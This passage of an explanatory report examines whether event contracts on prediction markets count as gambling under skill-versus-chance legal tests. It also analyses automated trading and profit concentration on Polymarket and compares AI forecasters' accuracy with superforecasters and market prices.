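Justice Karmeier dissented, partly because nobody had presented the studies at trial, so nobody had cross-examined the researchers. Karmeier also argued that the contest depended on how the athletes performed, which entrants cannot influence, and that chance can therefore defeat their skill, as Gibson Dunn's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That Daily Fantasy Sports Do Not Constitute Gambling* (2020) explains. The majority saw the contest as one of choosing players, which it considered a skill.

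Karmeier also quoted an old description of gambling's appeal as the hope of winning "by shrewd and lucky guessing". The Virginia Law Review note *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling* argues for reviving a test along these lines, known as the gambling instinct test. Better software would be a weak defense under that test, since shrewd guessing is part of gambling's appeal.

In *White v. Cuomo* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, also sided with the fantasy sites, by four votes to three according to Courthouse News. The legislature had authorized fantasy contests in 2016, and the plaintiffs argued that this violated the state constitution's ban on gambling. Two lower courts agreed, because entrants do not control the athletes. The majority declined to read the Penal Law's 1965 definition of gambling into the constitutional ban, which dates from 1894.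 It held that the ban does not cover contests in which entrants have substantial influence over the result and a neutral operator awards fixed prizes. The judges cited studies in which rosters picked by skilled people beat random ones more than 80 percent of the time.

The same opinion recognized that bets by nonparticipants on contests of skill are still gambling. A trader who buys a contract on a football game looks like a nonparticipant. To benefit from *White*, the trader would have to argue that the relevant contest is among traders and that the football game only supplies the score. The dissenting judges rejected that argument even for fantasy sports. In a passage reproduced by the New York Appellate Digest (2022), they wrote that combining several bets into a points total does not turn gambling into something else.

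The fantasy-sports reasoning also fits event contracts less well because the market price removes most of the advantage that knowledge would otherwise give, as a handicap does in golf. A random fantasy roster usually loses to a skilled one, but someone who buys 50-cent contracts at random will win about half the time if prices are accurate.

These courts were judging contests between people. Software came up in the poker case when DeRosa suggested that the data might be flawed because some online players may have unknowingly played against a computer. Applying the rulings to an AI agent therefore takes some extrapolation.

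### Does better forecasting remove the chance?

Carrasco and Acelas (2026), in *Use of AI in prediction markets*, argue that it partly does. Carrasco and Acelas, lawyers at a Colombian firm, start from the observation that traders in prediction markets already analyze data and sell positions before the event, much as financial traders do. Machine learning improves their forecasts, so results depend less on luck and more on information and analysis. As this continues, they argue, event contracts move away from bets and toward financial instruments. They propose that regulators classify a product by at least three things:

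1. How far it is possible to reduce the chance involved.
2. What role information and predictive ability play.
3. Whether participants can actively manage their positions.

Better data can make a contract less of a gamble for the trader who has them. A trader who can say only that an event is 50 percent likely faces as much uncertainty as someone betting on a coin toss, and the standard deviation of a one-dollar contract's payout is 50 cents. If better data justify a forecast of 90 percent, the standard deviation falls to 30 cents, and at 99 percent it is about 10 cents.

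The test is less convincing as a way of separating finance from gambling. Carrasco and Acelas set no thresholds and do not explain how to weigh its three parts. Customers of the betting exchange Betfair can also trade out of a position before the event, but British law treats them as gamblers. Sport is a bigger problem, because Carrasco and Acelas accept that sporting events contain an "irreducible element of randomness" and assume that prediction markets mostly concern economic, political and social questions. Their argument is therefore weakest for sports contracts, which are the ones states are trying hardest to stop.

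Their own evidence also suggests that much of software's accuracy may come from other people's prices. One study they cite, by Luke Boll at the University of Michigan, used more than 1,700 variables to predict college football results. Las Vegas betting lines were among the strongest predictors, and the models did considerably worse without them. A model that has learned to copy the bookmakers can be accurate without any advantage over them.

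Even a perfect forecast doesn't change the event. Karmeier makes this point about athletes, and Weinstein makes it about sports bettors. In a state that tests whether the bettor controls the event, forecasting skill probably wouldn't keep a trade from counting as gambling. A trader could pass that test only by gaining influence over the result, which is what worries the CFTC about mention markets. The control that could help a trader under state gambling law is therefore a problem under federal derivatives law.

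It can also be unclear whose skill a software forecast reflects. Illinois exempts prizes for the "actual contestants" in a genuine contest of skill, speed, strength or endurance. It also exempts prizes for the owners of animals or vehicles entered in such a contest, but it does not mention software. Someone who designed a forecasting system, chose its data and tested it has a fair claim to be the contestant. Someone who only rents the same agent as ten thousand other people has a much weaker claim. Choosing the agent takes some skill, but the forecasting skill belongs to the product or its developers.

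Under the Illinois recovery law, a gambling loser sues the winner rather than the website, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that neither an intermediary nor the use of screen names prevents such a suit. If Illinois established that event contracts were illegal gambling, a losing trader could in principle try to recover money from the owner of the agent on the other side, though tracing a loss to a specific winner on an exchange might be difficult.

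### One trade or 2,500

Suppose an agent buys contracts at 50 cents that have a 52 percent chance of paying out $1. Before fees, its expected profit is 2 cents a contract. Any one trade gains or loses 50 cents, so luck affects the result far more than the edge does. Over n independent trades of one contract each, the agent's expected total profit is 0.02n dollars, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√n dollars.

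| Trades | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $0.50 | 52% |
| 50 | $1 | $3.50 | 56% |
| 2,500 | $50 | $25 | 98% |

The agent's skill is the same in every row. After 50 trades it has about a one-in-three chance of having lost money, and after 2,500 it has almost certainly made money.

The predominance test requires a comparison between skill and chance, and one reasonable way to make it is to ask how much of the variation in traders' profits comes from differences in ability. Suppose half the traders have a 2-cent edge and the other half have a 2-cent disadvantage. The share of the variation that comes from skill is then

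0.0004n / (0.0004n + 0.25)

This is well under 1 percent for a single trade, 7 percent for 50 trades and 80 percent for 2,500. It passes 50 percent at about 625 trades. An agent that traded as often as the agents in *Prediction Arena* made decisions would reach that number in one to three weeks. A person who made one trade a week would need 12 years. By this measure, the same contract would be a game of skill for the agent and a game of chance for the person.

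The answer therefore depends on whether courts should assess a single trade or a series of trades, and the cases don't settle this. Weinstein counted hands over the several hours that DiCristina's customers usually played. The Illinois court classified a single day's contest, but relied on statistical studies of fantasy contests in general. DeRosa's argument for judging a single hand is stronger for event contracts than it was for poker, because each contract has its own question and payout, and many customers may buy only a few. State laws generally classify the activity and not the individual player, so a court would probably have to choose a typical number of trades. Automated traders would greatly raise that number without changing the contract or what ordinary customers do.

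Fees matter even more here than the house's cut does in poker. Kalshi's 1.75-cent taker fee reduces the 2-cent edge to a quarter of a cent. An agent paying it would need about 160,000 trades instead of 2,500 to be equally sure of finishing ahead. The calculation also assumes the trades are independent. If the results of the 2,500 trades had a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because the agent made the same mistake about many related events, the standard deviation would rise from $25 to about $127. The agent would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of losing money even without fees.

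Better-informed agents may leave ordinary people with little except luck and fees. If agents have made the price accurate, a person who takes a 50-cent offer has an even chance of winning and, on average, loses the fee. Someone who leaves an offer open can do worse if fast agents react to news first. The Illinois Supreme Court noted a similar problem on fantasy sports sites, where new players were often reluctant to join because skilled ones could dominate the contests. The court treated this as further evidence of skill. A predominance test can therefore exempt a contest from gambling law because inexperienced customers reliably lose. Carrasco and Acelas recognize the imbalance between people with advanced tools and people without them, and suggest rules on transparency and on identifying automated systems.

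Agents may also cancel out one another's skill. If everyone adopts similar models and the gap between good and bad traders shrinks until they are only 0.2 cents above and below the price, skill accounts for half of the variation in profits only after 62,500 trades. Luck then has more to do with who wins, even if everyone forecasts better than before. Carrasco and Acelas predict nearly the opposite. A match between two equally good golfers is still a game of skill, but trading differs because a golfer who stopped using that skill would lose badly, while a trader who stopped forecasting and accepted an accurate price would lose only the fee.

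### Lockhart's test

In *Betting on Everything* (2025), the law professor Karl Lockhart distinguishes investing from gambling by whether a product lets a business pass on a risk that already exists or creates a new risk in order to sell it. Lockhart rejects four other tests, including skill, because research helps many gamblers as well as investors. Both activities can be safe or risky, and quick or slow. Owning an underlying asset doesn't separate them either, because in most futures trades neither side owns the commodity or plans to buy it.

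A hotel that would lose bookings in a hurricane bears that risk whether or not anyone trades on it, and a contract on the hurricane can move some of the risk to somebody else. Roulette creates a risk that nobody faces until they bet. If gambling means taking a risk that the game itself creates, poker remains gambling however skillful the players are. Political and even sports contracts look, in Lockhart's words, "in some ways more like investing", because some businesses depend on who wins.

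This makes the legal question much simpler for AI agents. The hurricane threatens the hotel whether a person, a script or a language model forecasts it, so no court has to work out whose skill produced the forecast or how many trades to count. The agent will usually have no risk of its own to pass on, but that doesn't count against it, because a hotel that wants protection needs someone to take the other side, and an agent may offer a better price than a person would.

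The test's weakness is that almost any event affects somebody's business. Lockhart asks, but does not answer, which risks businesses should be allowed to transfer and how many businesses must be transferring risk before a market counts as an investment market. A sports contract with one bar owner hedging and 100,000 fans betting would pass a lenient version of the test and fail a strict one. If agents greatly increased speculative trading, they would lower the share of trading used for hedging, even if hedgers got better prices.

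According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Prediction Market Boom* (2026), Ilya Beylin, another law professor, describes a gradual drift from agricultural futures to contracts on Taylor Swift albums and the investor Bill Ackman's tweets. Beylin wants the CFTC to delist event contracts that have no meaningful use for hedging or pricing, which would return them to state law. This test resembles Lockhart's but is stricter, since a risk that somebody could conceivably hedge would not be enough.

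Lockhart thinks a contract can be unsafe for the public even if it is called an investment. Lockhart argues that the people with the best data and algorithms will win in every such market, and that ordinary traders without them are "fated to trade poorly". Lockhart therefore suggests limiting how much retail customers can put into certain products, whether the law calls them investments or bets. US crowdfunding rules already cap what ordinary investors may spend at a percentage of their income or net worth.

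## Trading records: how much is automated and who profits

Polymarket offers a way to check Lockhart's prediction about who wins in these markets. Its trades settle on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which wallet (account) traded what, when and at what price. In those records, programs place most of the trades, and a small minority of wallets, many of them automated, makes most of the profit. The evidence that AI agents in particular dominate the trading is much weaker.

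### Where the popular figures come from

The claim that AI agents account for more than 30 percent of trading circulated widely in 2026. Noda (2026) made it that January in *The Great Prediction War*, a post on the blog of BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure. Noda applies the figure to the number of trades in one place and to volume in another, and gives no source or method for either. Bots make many tiny trades, so their share of trades can be larger than their share of volume.

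*AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* (March 2026), a CoinDesk interview with David Minarsch, cites the analytics platform LayerHub for the finding that more than 30 percent of Polymarket wallets use AI agents. It does not explain how LayerHub identified those wallets. Minarsch's company, Valory, offers an agent called Polystrat that trades on Polymarket for its users.

The figure of 30 percent of wallets having an AI agent is hard to believe. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg, April 2026) counted two million wallets active since early 2025, so 30 percent would be about 600,000. Almost half of the two million had made or lost less than $10, which looks more like people trying the site once or twice. Polystrat made about 4,200 trades in roughly its first month. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized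 Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) counted 255 million fills (matches of all or part of an order) on Polymarket in 28 days of February and March, so Polystrat's share was a few trades in every 100,000.

The third popular figure is that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets are bots. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) takes it from a "simple review" of the public leaderboard, and *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026) attributes that review to Stacy Muur. The review counted bots of any kind. Chepkova's main example, a wallet named 0x8dxd, turned roughly $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading 15-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices. The bot tracked prices on the large crypto exchanges and bought on Polymarket before the price there caught up, which a simple script can do without forecasting anything.

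Jeff, who writes for the investment firm IOSG Ventures, rightly objects that the 20 most profitable wallets can't show how bots do in general, because they were chosen for their profits. Jeff's essay instead compares a "return rate" of about 37 percent for AI agents with 7 to 13 percent for people, but this is a mistake. In the CoinDesk interview, Minarsch gives 37 percent as the share of Polystrat agents that were in profit, so most of them weren't.

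### Telling a program from a person

Polymarket does not label bots at registration or on the blockchain, as 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* points out. Researchers have to infer automation from behavior, so their answers depend heavily on the rule they use to identify bots.

The simplest way to identify bots is to count trades. Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego classifies a wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or makes 1,000 trades in total. Silverman and colleagues applied this rule to about 16 months of data, so a person who averaged a little over two trades a day throughout that period would count as a bot.

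*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, uses a stricter test. It counts a wallet as machine-run if, within one month, the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and its median wait between orders was under a minute. Bitquery timed orders instead of fills because a large order can go on filling while its owner sleeps. Timing fills would have raised the number of machine-run wallets from 12,685 to 17,329 and their share of the money from 28 to 44 percent.

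*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the data platform Dune, covers only Polymarket's short crypto contracts. It combines the number of trades with the days and hours of activity.

| Study | Period | Minimum for a bot | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues | Jan 2025–Apr 2026 | 50 trades per active day, or 1,000 in total | 5% of wallets, 75% of volume |
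| Armani | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,000 trades over 10 days | 55–62% of volume in 5- and 15-minute crypto contracts |
| Bitquery | Sep 2025–Aug 2026 | Orders around the clock, typically under a minute apart | 0.5% of wallets, 63% of trades, 28% of money |

The wallet and volume shares in the top row come from PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*, which summarizes the Bloomberg analysis.

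No such rule can identify a language model, because the blockchain records an order's price, size, time and wallet, and these can be identical whether a language model, a short script or a person made the decision. Some people also trade in ways that look automated. Armani counts 231 outside tools registered with Polymarket, including messaging bots that let people bet with one tap on whether bitcoin will rise or fall.

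AI agents can be mistaken for human traders. An agent that waits at least 15 minutes between decisions, like those in *Prediction Arena*, would usually fail Bitquery's one-minute test and be counted as an ordinary trader. The strictest count of bots therefore probably leaves out most agents that stop to research a question. A few agents are openly identified as such, including the Polymarket trader in QuickNode's *Agent #368* (2026), an entry in a public registry. But registration is voluntary, and the entry doesn't show how the agent decided on any particular trade.

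Outsiders can learn even less from Kalshi's public data. Its trade report has no user identifier (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*), so they can't follow one trader from trade to trade. That means they can't tell which accounts behave like bots or how unevenly profits are distributed. Regulators should be able to do so with the identity data that the CFTC will require from January 2027.

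### How much of the trading is automated

Bitquery's record covers 1.65 billion trades, worth $34 billion, by 2.35 million wallets between September 1, 2025 and August 19, 2026. Bitquery estimates that machine-run wallets traded 28 percent of the money. This is close to the popular 30 percent figure only by coincidence, because Bitquery counted automated traders of every kind and the popular figure does not.

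Automated wallets' share of the money traded rose from about 16 percent in September 2025 to about 29 percent in July 2026. By August 2026, 49 percent of the money matched had an automated wallet on at least one side of the trade, up from about a quarter a year earlier. No single firm seems to be responsible for the growth, since the ten largest automated wallets accounted for only about a sixth of automated trading.

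The machines' share of trading also rises as a contract nears settlement. Machine-run wallets traded 55 percent of the money in the last 15 minutes, but only 16 percent when more than a week remained. Armani found a similar pattern in crypto contracts, where bots' share of volume fell from 62 percent in 15-minute markets to 31 percent in those lasting four hours or more. This would make sense if most bots profit from speed. A language model that takes several minutes to read the news is of little use in a five-minute bitcoin market.

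AI may still be responsible for some of the growth, because language models can write the scripts. Jeff argues that building a bot like 0x8dxd used to be a serious engineering project, but that coding agents now let someone prototype one in a weekend. A bot built this way could trade without using AI.

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) covers 1.14 billion fills by 3.1 million wallets from November 2022 to August 2026. One percent of wallets did 79 percent of the trading by value, and 1 percent of events attracted 64 percent of it. Only three wallets were among both the 100 that traded the most money and the 100 that traded in the most events. Many bots trade across a wide range of events, but the wallets that traded the most money mostly did not.

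### Trading with oneself

Some of the volume is fake because it comes from wash trading, in which one owner is on both sides of a trade, usually through different wallets, and so takes no risk. On Polymarket, a common suspected motive is to earn cryptocurrency rewards for being active.

Researchers at Columbia University looked for groups of wallets that traded often with one another and seldom with others. They flagged 14 percent of 1.26 million wallets, according to Fortune (2025). They estimated that this activity made up about 60 percent of trading in December 2024, 5 percent in May 2025 and 20 percent in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports a three-year average of 25 percent.

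Other methods give lower figures. Dubach searched 600 markets for wallets acting as their own counterparty and found a median share of 1 percent and a maximum of 22 percent. This is a lower bound because the search misses owners who spread their trades over enough wallets. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) measures how concentrated each wallet's trading is by summing the squares of its trading partners' shares. A wallet that trades equally with two partners scores 0.5. Wallets scoring 0.5 or more were 18 percent of all wallets but made only 4 percent of purchases by value.

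A high score doesn't prove wash trading, since someone who has traded only once or twice will also get one. Estimates of Polymarket's fake volume vary so much by month and method that a figure means almost nothing without a date. Wash trading also affects estimates of automation, because it is tedious to do by hand and programs probably do most of it. Programs' share of real trading may therefore be smaller than their share of all trading.

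### Who makes money

Silverman and colleagues cite research from the University of Toronto and elsewhere that found about 69 percent of Polymarket traders have lost money since 2022, while the top 1 percent took three quarters of the profits. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) found almost the same share of losers among 1.54 million wallets in 2026. The top 1 percent, about 15,400 wallets, made 89 percent of all gains.

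The Bloomberg analysis found that more than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had gained that much. The wallets that met Della Vedova's definition of a bot made $131 million as a group, and the remaining traders lost the same amount. Most of the bots also lost money, and the group profited mainly because 823 wallets made more than $100,000 each.

Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than bots did, but bought later and paid more. Jeff gives the example of a bot that buys a contract at 55 cents and a person who later buys the same contract at 72. If the event has a 65 percent chance of happening, the bot gains 10 cents a contract on average and the person loses 7, though both made the same prediction.

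Posting offers also pays better than accepting them. In the Toronto study, most of the profits went to market makers, especially in sports, though profits were spread more evenly in categories such as weather. Silverman and colleagues conclude that fast automated traders now largely fill the role of the sportsbook. Market making doesn't seem to be a monopoly, though. In the typical market in Dubach's data, offers were spread as widely as if about 32 equally large makers had posted them, although a few markets depended on far fewer.

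Polymarket's live data feed shows changes in the order book but not who started a trade, so studies of makers and takers that rely on the feed have to guess. Dubach found that such guesses matched the blockchain record only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Results on who profits from whom are therefore reliable only if they use the blockchain record.

Bitquery's results are less favorable to bots. It analyzed every market that both opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 2026, covering $860 million of trading. Automated wallets lost $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after fees. Other wallets gained $772,000 before fees but lost $3.9 million after fees. About 34 percent of automated wallets made a profit, compared with 38 percent of the others.

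The two analyses differ partly because Bitquery used a stricter definition and covered only nine days of short-lived markets. The machines' loss before fees was less than 0.1 percent of the money traded, so another week of data might easily have reversed it. Fees probably also explain part of the difference. Polymarket charged takers nothing until January 7, 2026, when it introduced a fee on short crypto contracts. According to Jeff, the wallet 0x8dxd had been winning 98 percent of its trades, and its overall win rate has since fallen to about 55 percent. It kept trading and had paid $1.8 million in fees by August.

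Arbitrage has been a steadier source of profit. Chepkova cites *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), which estimates that arbitrage traders made about $40 million on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025.

It is harder to establish whether the winners are skilled. Jia and Sun screened wallets for winning records over 90 and 180 days, which left 1,101 candidates, and then simulated how often a wallet could pass a test for skill by luck alone. Related bets were the main difficulty, because a wallet that backs one party in ten Senate races may in effect have made a single bet. Between 12.5 and 39.4 percent of the wallets labeled skilled were false positives when the test ignored such links, compared with about half a percent when it accounted for them. Some traders do seem to have lasting skill. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that found a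 small group of them, whose trades tended to come before prices became more accurate.

Few ordinary traders make enough trades for their results to show whether they are skilled. Pew Research Center (2026) sampled 11,989 active Polymarket wallets and found that the median user had placed 46 trades. In the last section's example, a trader with a 2-cent edge still had about a one-in-three chance of having lost money overall after 50 trades.

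Less is known about small traders on Kalshi. Analysts at the financial firm Citizens suggested that Kalshi's customers lose proportionately more than users of sports betting apps do, but Kalshi rejected the analysis. Academic studies of Kalshi can compare makers with takers, or cheap contracts with expensive ones, but they can't show how many customers lose or whether the winners are bots, because they don't have user identifiers.

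### How accurate the prices are

Long shots have been poor bets on Polymarket, as on Kalshi, but the size of the average loss depends on how it is calculated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Before fees, buyers who paid less than 10 cents per contract lost 19 percent of the money they spent, while those who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.8 percent. The 19 percent estimate is so uncertain that the researchers could not rule out a loss of zero.

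When each contract had equal weight, the loss on long shots shrank to 6 percent. When related contracts were grouped into events and each event had equal weight, long shots made a 4 percent profit. The results differ because an election with 20 candidates counts 20 times under the first method but once under the second, and long shots tended to do worst in events with many contracts. The usual long-shot bias appeared clearly in crypto and politics but not in sports, where long shots made money. A trader or an AI agent that marked down every cheap contract by a fixed amount would therefore often be wrong.

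Long shots are also expensive to trade, which makes errors in their prices harder to correct. Dubach found that spreads, relative to price, were roughly three to four times as wide for contracts priced below 10 cents as for those near 50 cents.

Mancino and colleagues tested whether popular markets are more accurate. They took the 1,000 Polymarket contracts with the most volume between January 2024 and March 2026, and kept 679 that had a clear result and a price from a week before resolution. They measured accuracy by the distance between that price and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. They ranked the contracts by attention, a combination of volume, number of transactions and number of wallets.

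They classed a market as "well-calibrated" only if its error was 0.25 or less. Their headline finding is that these markets accounted for 68 percent of the volume and had an average error of 0.03, but the cutoff guaranteed a low average. Across all 679 markets, their figures imply an average error of about 0.16 a week before resolution and 0.09 a day before. The quarter of markets with the most attention had an average error of 0.08 a week before resolution, compared with 0.18 for the rest.

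This is decent evidence that popular markets end up closer to the truth, but it doesn't prove that attention improved the prices, because the popular markets may have had more predictable outcomes. The measure also counts errors even when prices are well calibrated. If an event really has a 60 percent chance, a price of 60 cents is exactly right, yet its expected error is 0.48. A week before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket priced a Trump victory at 67 cents, which counted as an error of 0.33 and put one of the exchange's largest markets in the inaccurate group. The contract on Khamenei leaving office stood at 2 cents a week before the strikes that killed him. A single outcome can't show whether that price was terrible or reasonable for an unlikely event.

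The same caution applies to the Brier score of 0.09 that Schall gives for prediction markets. A collection of perfectly priced 10-cent contracts would also score 0.09, even though identical prices can't show which of the events will happen. A useful comparison needs another forecast of the same events made at the same time.

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices on interest rates, inflation and unemployment with professional forecasts and interest-rate futures. Kalshi's prices were about as accurate overall, and for headline inflation they were more accurate than Bloomberg's consensus forecast. This is probably the best evidence that Kalshi's prices can be useful to economists. But it rests on few events, since the United States publishes only 12 inflation figures a year, and economic contracts are a tiny part of what Kalshi's customers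 trade.

### Customers' own agents

AI agents' share of trading could rise quickly because connecting an agent to a market has become easy. Polymarket accepts orders from programs and has published free software for building agents, according to Jeff. *Prediction Arena*'s agents traded on both Polymarket and Kalshi through ordinary APIs. But these routes mainly suit people who can write code or are willing to entrust their money to a product like Polystrat.

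Brokers can reach many more customers. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading service. The agents could trade only shares at first, and the company listed event contracts as "coming soon". *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by September 29, and announces agents built into the company's own app. Those accounts aren't evidence that AI agents already trade event contracts in large numbers.

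Jeff reports that more than a million Robinhood customers have traded 9 billion event contracts. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood's built-in agents will reach millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. If Robinhood lets these agents trade event contracts, many small traders could soon rely on forecasts from two companies' models. Outside researchers would have trouble noticing the change in Kalshi's contracts, because the exchange's public trade report would show more trades but not who or what made them.

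## Live tests of AI forecasters and traders

If Robinhood lets its customers' agents trade event contracts, the effect on prices will depend on how well language models forecast. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. It is much less clear whether their forecasts contain information that market prices don't already reflect. Most AI agents that researchers have tested as traders lost money.

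Good tests use events that haven't happened yet, because a model asked who won the 2024 election may remember the answer. Researchers can also use old questions and limit the system's web searches to earlier pages, but later information can still get through. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, found its accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses from the forecasting website Metaculus, objects that this comparison used two rounds of questions that had already resolved, and that 1.65 percent of the search results leaked later information. The system's live test covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

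### Against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known live comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are "market" questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Polymarket uses real money, so the other "prices" are play-money prices or averages of people's forecasts. Entrants see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

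In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. By August it scored 76.6 on market questions against the superforecasters' 75.6, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. These scores use the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected that AI would draw level on market questions in August and overall in November, slightly later than it did.

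The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with forecasts people made two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

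Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, on subjects such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the professionals' median forecast with the median forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though many bots searched the web and could have found market prices on similar questions.

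For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.0, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the latest score as −0.26. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

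Individual human forecasters still have a small lead over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the bots trailed the Pros by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, the type most like event contracts, but beat them by 3.47 on 21 numerical questions, though both samples are small.

A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them forecast badly. A market weights traders by money rather than equally, so the good agents could still dominate its price, but only if they have the most money.

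AI agents have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes was leading and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems. This lag matters for ordinary traders because a broker's built-in agent is more likely to run on a general model.

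### What an AI forecast adds to the price

Both the superforecasters and the AI systems on ForecastBench had seen a price, and copying it would have earned a respectable score. Dominus worked out how respectable from 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved. ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the market's score on the same questions, and converts the average difference, A, into the index:

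Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August. On their questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. Their A is the difference, −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6. Someone who copied the price that entrants saw would have an index of 70.9.

ForecastBench runs its own set of basic models with and without the market price. Their typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by simply repeating the price. Published figures from different dates can't be compared directly because C changes as questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters'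 index had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed.

Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entrants were shown, which is a little unfair to them because the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. When compared with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

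Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and both would pass if tested alone. Dominus argues that judging them this way is fair because other people had already singled them out. This argument is strong for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for leading the same leaderboard, and the leader of a large field has usually had luck as well as skill.

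Good Judgment pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Copying could explain this, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because half the market questions had prices within 5 cents of zero or a dollar, and any sensible forecaster would have agreed with most of those.

A better test is to combine the forecast with the price and see whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone. The simplest version estimates a weight, w, from questions that have resolved:

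outcome − price = w × (AI forecast − price) + error

A trader should ignore the AI forecast if w is zero, because it adds nothing, and ignore the price if w is 1. Researchers need to estimate w on one set of questions and check the combined forecast on another, because a weight fitted to past results will always appear to help on those results.

Suppose w is 0.2 and an agent estimates the chance at 40 percent when a Yes contract costs 30 cents. The best combined estimate is 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32 percent. After Kalshi's taker fee, the expected profit is about half a cent a contract, compared with the 8.5 cents implied by the agent's estimate.

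Value this small is hard to detect. If w is 0.2 and the AI typically disagrees with the price by 10 percentage points, the combination improves the Brier score by only 0.2² × 0.1² = 0.0004. With a market as accurate as the one in Dominus's data, that improvement would reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for statistical significance, only after about 3,000 independent questions. None of the live comparisons between people and AI included close to that many questions.

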